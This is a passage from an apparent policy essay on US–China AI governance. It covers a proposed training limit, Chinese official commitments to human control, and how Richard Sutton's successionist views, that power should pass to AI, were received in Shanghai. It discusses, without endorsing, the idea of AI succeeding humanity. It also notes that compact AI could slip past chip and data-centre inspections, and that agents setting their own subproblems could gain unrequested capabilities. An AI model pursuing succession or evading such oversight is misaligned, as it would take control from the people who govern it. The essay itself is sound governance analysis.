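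The supporters would probably disagree about how the limit should end. If it lapsed after ten years unless every country renewed it, one government could restart the race by refusing. If lifting it required every country's agreement instead, any government could keep it in place forever. A defender of permanent human rule would prefer the second rule, whereas Faggella would have reason to dislike both. Countries could choose a large majority vote instead, but they would still have to decide whether they were voting on safety, public consent or the worth of the successor. They could postpone that argument, as scientists who hoped for nuclear disarmament did when they backed arms control as a temporary measure.

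Verification would also make it less important to know what the other side believes. If Chinese officials suspected that an American executive secretly wanted AI to take over, inspectors could still count his company's chips, even though no one could check his beliefs.

Sutton's research could undermine the limit more than his opinions do. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), a press interview from Shanghai, an interviewer says the 20-watt AI Sutton hopes to build would have a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI system. It would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as an efficient refrigerator. Nobody has built such a system, but if Sutton succeeded, inspectors looking for huge data centres would miss it.

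Sutton also says in the interview that openness about advanced research lowers the risk of misuse. Faggella wants AI projects to be more transparent too, so the two could perhaps agree on some disclosure rules. But publishing a method helps rivals use it as well as helping inspectors know what to look for.

### Human control in China

A training limit would achieve little without China, whose official texts explicitly endorse human control. In 2021, a government expert committee issued ethical norms that give people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. The norms also call for AI to always remain under human control. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats that aim, and a national safety framework from 2025 includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

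The rights to refuse and halt AI are forms of operational control, but the word "always", read literally, comes closer to permanent human rule than the joint expert statements do. It is still weak evidence that China has decided never to share power with a wise AI, because officials writing rules for current technology may not have been thinking about one centuries from now.

Neither the texts nor the joint expert statements specify which humans should be in control. Chatham House noted in 2024 that China is more explicit than Western democracies in defining AI risks in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Chinese and Western negotiators could therefore sign the same sentence about human control and mean different things by it.

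Chinese leaders do not always emphasise human control to foreign audiences. РБК's *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал не дать нейросетям уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, quotes Premier Li Qiang calling for a global governance framework with broad consensus. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same event, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub that people must teach never to want to eat them. He proposed that countries do their own safety research and share the results, which governments could do without agreeing about much else.

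In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by leading technical and policy figures and found concern in both countries about AI escaping human control. Statements by prominent people cannot show how common this concern was, especially in China, where public dissent is risky.

Chinese scholars disagree about humanity's place. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang warned that an AI with self-awareness could end human dominance, and argued for technical limits to prevent this. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the 2023 extinction statement, hopes for a society in which humans and AI live together and have duties to each other. Song Bing, who edited a collection of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers, suggests that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions are less centred on humans than much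 Western thought. She thinks this may help explain why some Chinese thinkers are less alarmed by AI.

None of these positions amounts to successionism. Living alongside AI is different from making way for it, and a person can doubt that humans are the centre of the universe without wanting them to lose their governments. Three writers cannot represent Chinese scholarship. The subject now also has institutional backing. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨, 陈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on the risks and ethics of superintelligence, lists advisers from several universities and from China's electronics standards institute.

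Sun spent two weeks in China and found little open resistance to AI. She attributes this partly to people's belief that technology will advance whatever they do, and partly to their fear of a government that supports AI and represses protest. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence about whether they would want AI to rule. The government does sometimes respond to discontent. Sun says Matt Sheehan, a scholar of Chinese policy, told her that protests over robotaxis in Wuhan helped prompt work on labour rules.

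### Sutton's reception in Shanghai

Sutton has presented his ideas in Shanghai several times, including in his talk "AI Succession" at the 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. There is little public evidence of how the audience responded, though the organisers invited him back three years later.

His speech at the Inclusion Conference in September 2025 received friendly coverage. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English website published a report, which China Daily also carried, setting out his four-step argument that power will flow to the most intelligent. The report included his call to embrace AI with courage and pride, and quoted no critic. It described AI as the next step in the evolution of the universe but did not explain what would happen to humans. Another article on the city's website, *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), covered his criticism of training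 AI on human data.

The coverage shows that an official website was willing to publish successionist ideas, at least in a mild form and in English, but not that officials agreed with them. One step in Sutton's argument is that the world lacks a consensus, and Li Qiang had asked the world to build one only weeks earlier.

Chinese reports of Sutton's speeches in July 2026 barely mention the future of humanity. According to the business outlet Yicai, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that current models repackage human knowledge and that future systems must learn from experience. The trade outlet C114 reports that he criticised excessive hype and panic, and called for multilateral cooperation that benefits everyone. That call is compatible with a treaty, but too vague to count as support for a limit on training.

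Two days later he spoke about his design for superintelligence. ScienceNet reports that he wants to give AI agents full power to define their own subproblems, the smaller tasks they solve on the way to a goal. ScienceNet presents this as an engineering idea, but it also matters for operational control, because an agent that chooses its own subproblems may acquire skills its makers never asked for.

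In the press interview that day, Sutton also described a "robot kindergarten", a project in Beijing to raise robots as individuals that can grow, until they join and serve human society. He has compared AI to children elsewhere, but here the grown robots serve people instead of succeeding them. Either Sutton left succession out of these appearances or the reporters did. In both cases, Chinese readers of this coverage would mainly have seen him as a critic of large language models.

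Experts with very different advice have also spoken in Shanghai. In a 2026 speech there, Joseph Sifakis, who won the 2007 Turing Award, called for global standards and joint regulation of AI. ITHome reports that he wanted people to govern the systems they already have, and feared that talk of superintelligence lets companies avoid responsibility for present dangers. An invitation to speak in Shanghai is therefore poor evidence that the hosts share a speaker's view.

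### Other explanations for experts' limited influence

In his thesis on the United States and China, Kalish attributes the AI safety community's lack of lasting influence to great-power competition. This gives reason to doubt that successionist dissent is the main obstacle to AI policy. If it were, experts should have more influence where the dissent is weaker or less visible.

In the United States, Kalish finds that the Biden administration was initially receptive to safety regulation, before political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and strategic interests prevailed. Sutton had defended succession since 2015, so his dissent cannot easily explain the change in officials' receptiveness. In China, the government supported ethical principles and gave experts roles in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Experts there failed to win lasting influence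 even though successionism appears to have played little part.

This comparison is suggestive, but two countries are too few to settle the matter. Rivalry does not explain everything Kalish describes, since political fragmentation and the push for deregulation also have domestic causes. Dissent could still make experts a little less persuasive, even if it is not the main reason governments ignore them.

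Some cooperation has continued despite competition. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay honoured in a 2026 contest, argues that research cooperation on AI governance grew under the second Trump administration while policy cooperation broke down. Its examples include a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Kalish could reply that a glossary is not a policy. Still, researchers from the rival countries worked together without first having to settle whether humans should stay in control permanently.

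Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers another explanation, which is that in both governments the people who best understand how to test AI often cannot make rules, and the people who can often lack the skill to evaluate advanced systems. Complete agreement among experts would not fix this, because a unanimous report could still go to an office with no power to act on it.

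Experts have had some success with very limited agreements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how China came to set up CnAISDA, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Concern about AI safety began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. When senior Chinese figures joined the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, they helped make safety a legitimate policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth. The statement doesn't mention human control, so people could sign it without agreeing about succession.

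Governments may not need shared values to reduce the danger from AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China can each make AI safer out of national self-interest, whatever the other does, and that talks can help each learn about the other's safety practices. Self-interest also gives rulers a reason to reject successionism, since a handover would take power from them along with everyone else. But it may also lead each government to give AI more authority over weapons, budgets and research to keep up with its rival. The two countries could then drift into a handover that neither government wanted, even if successionists had persuaded no one.
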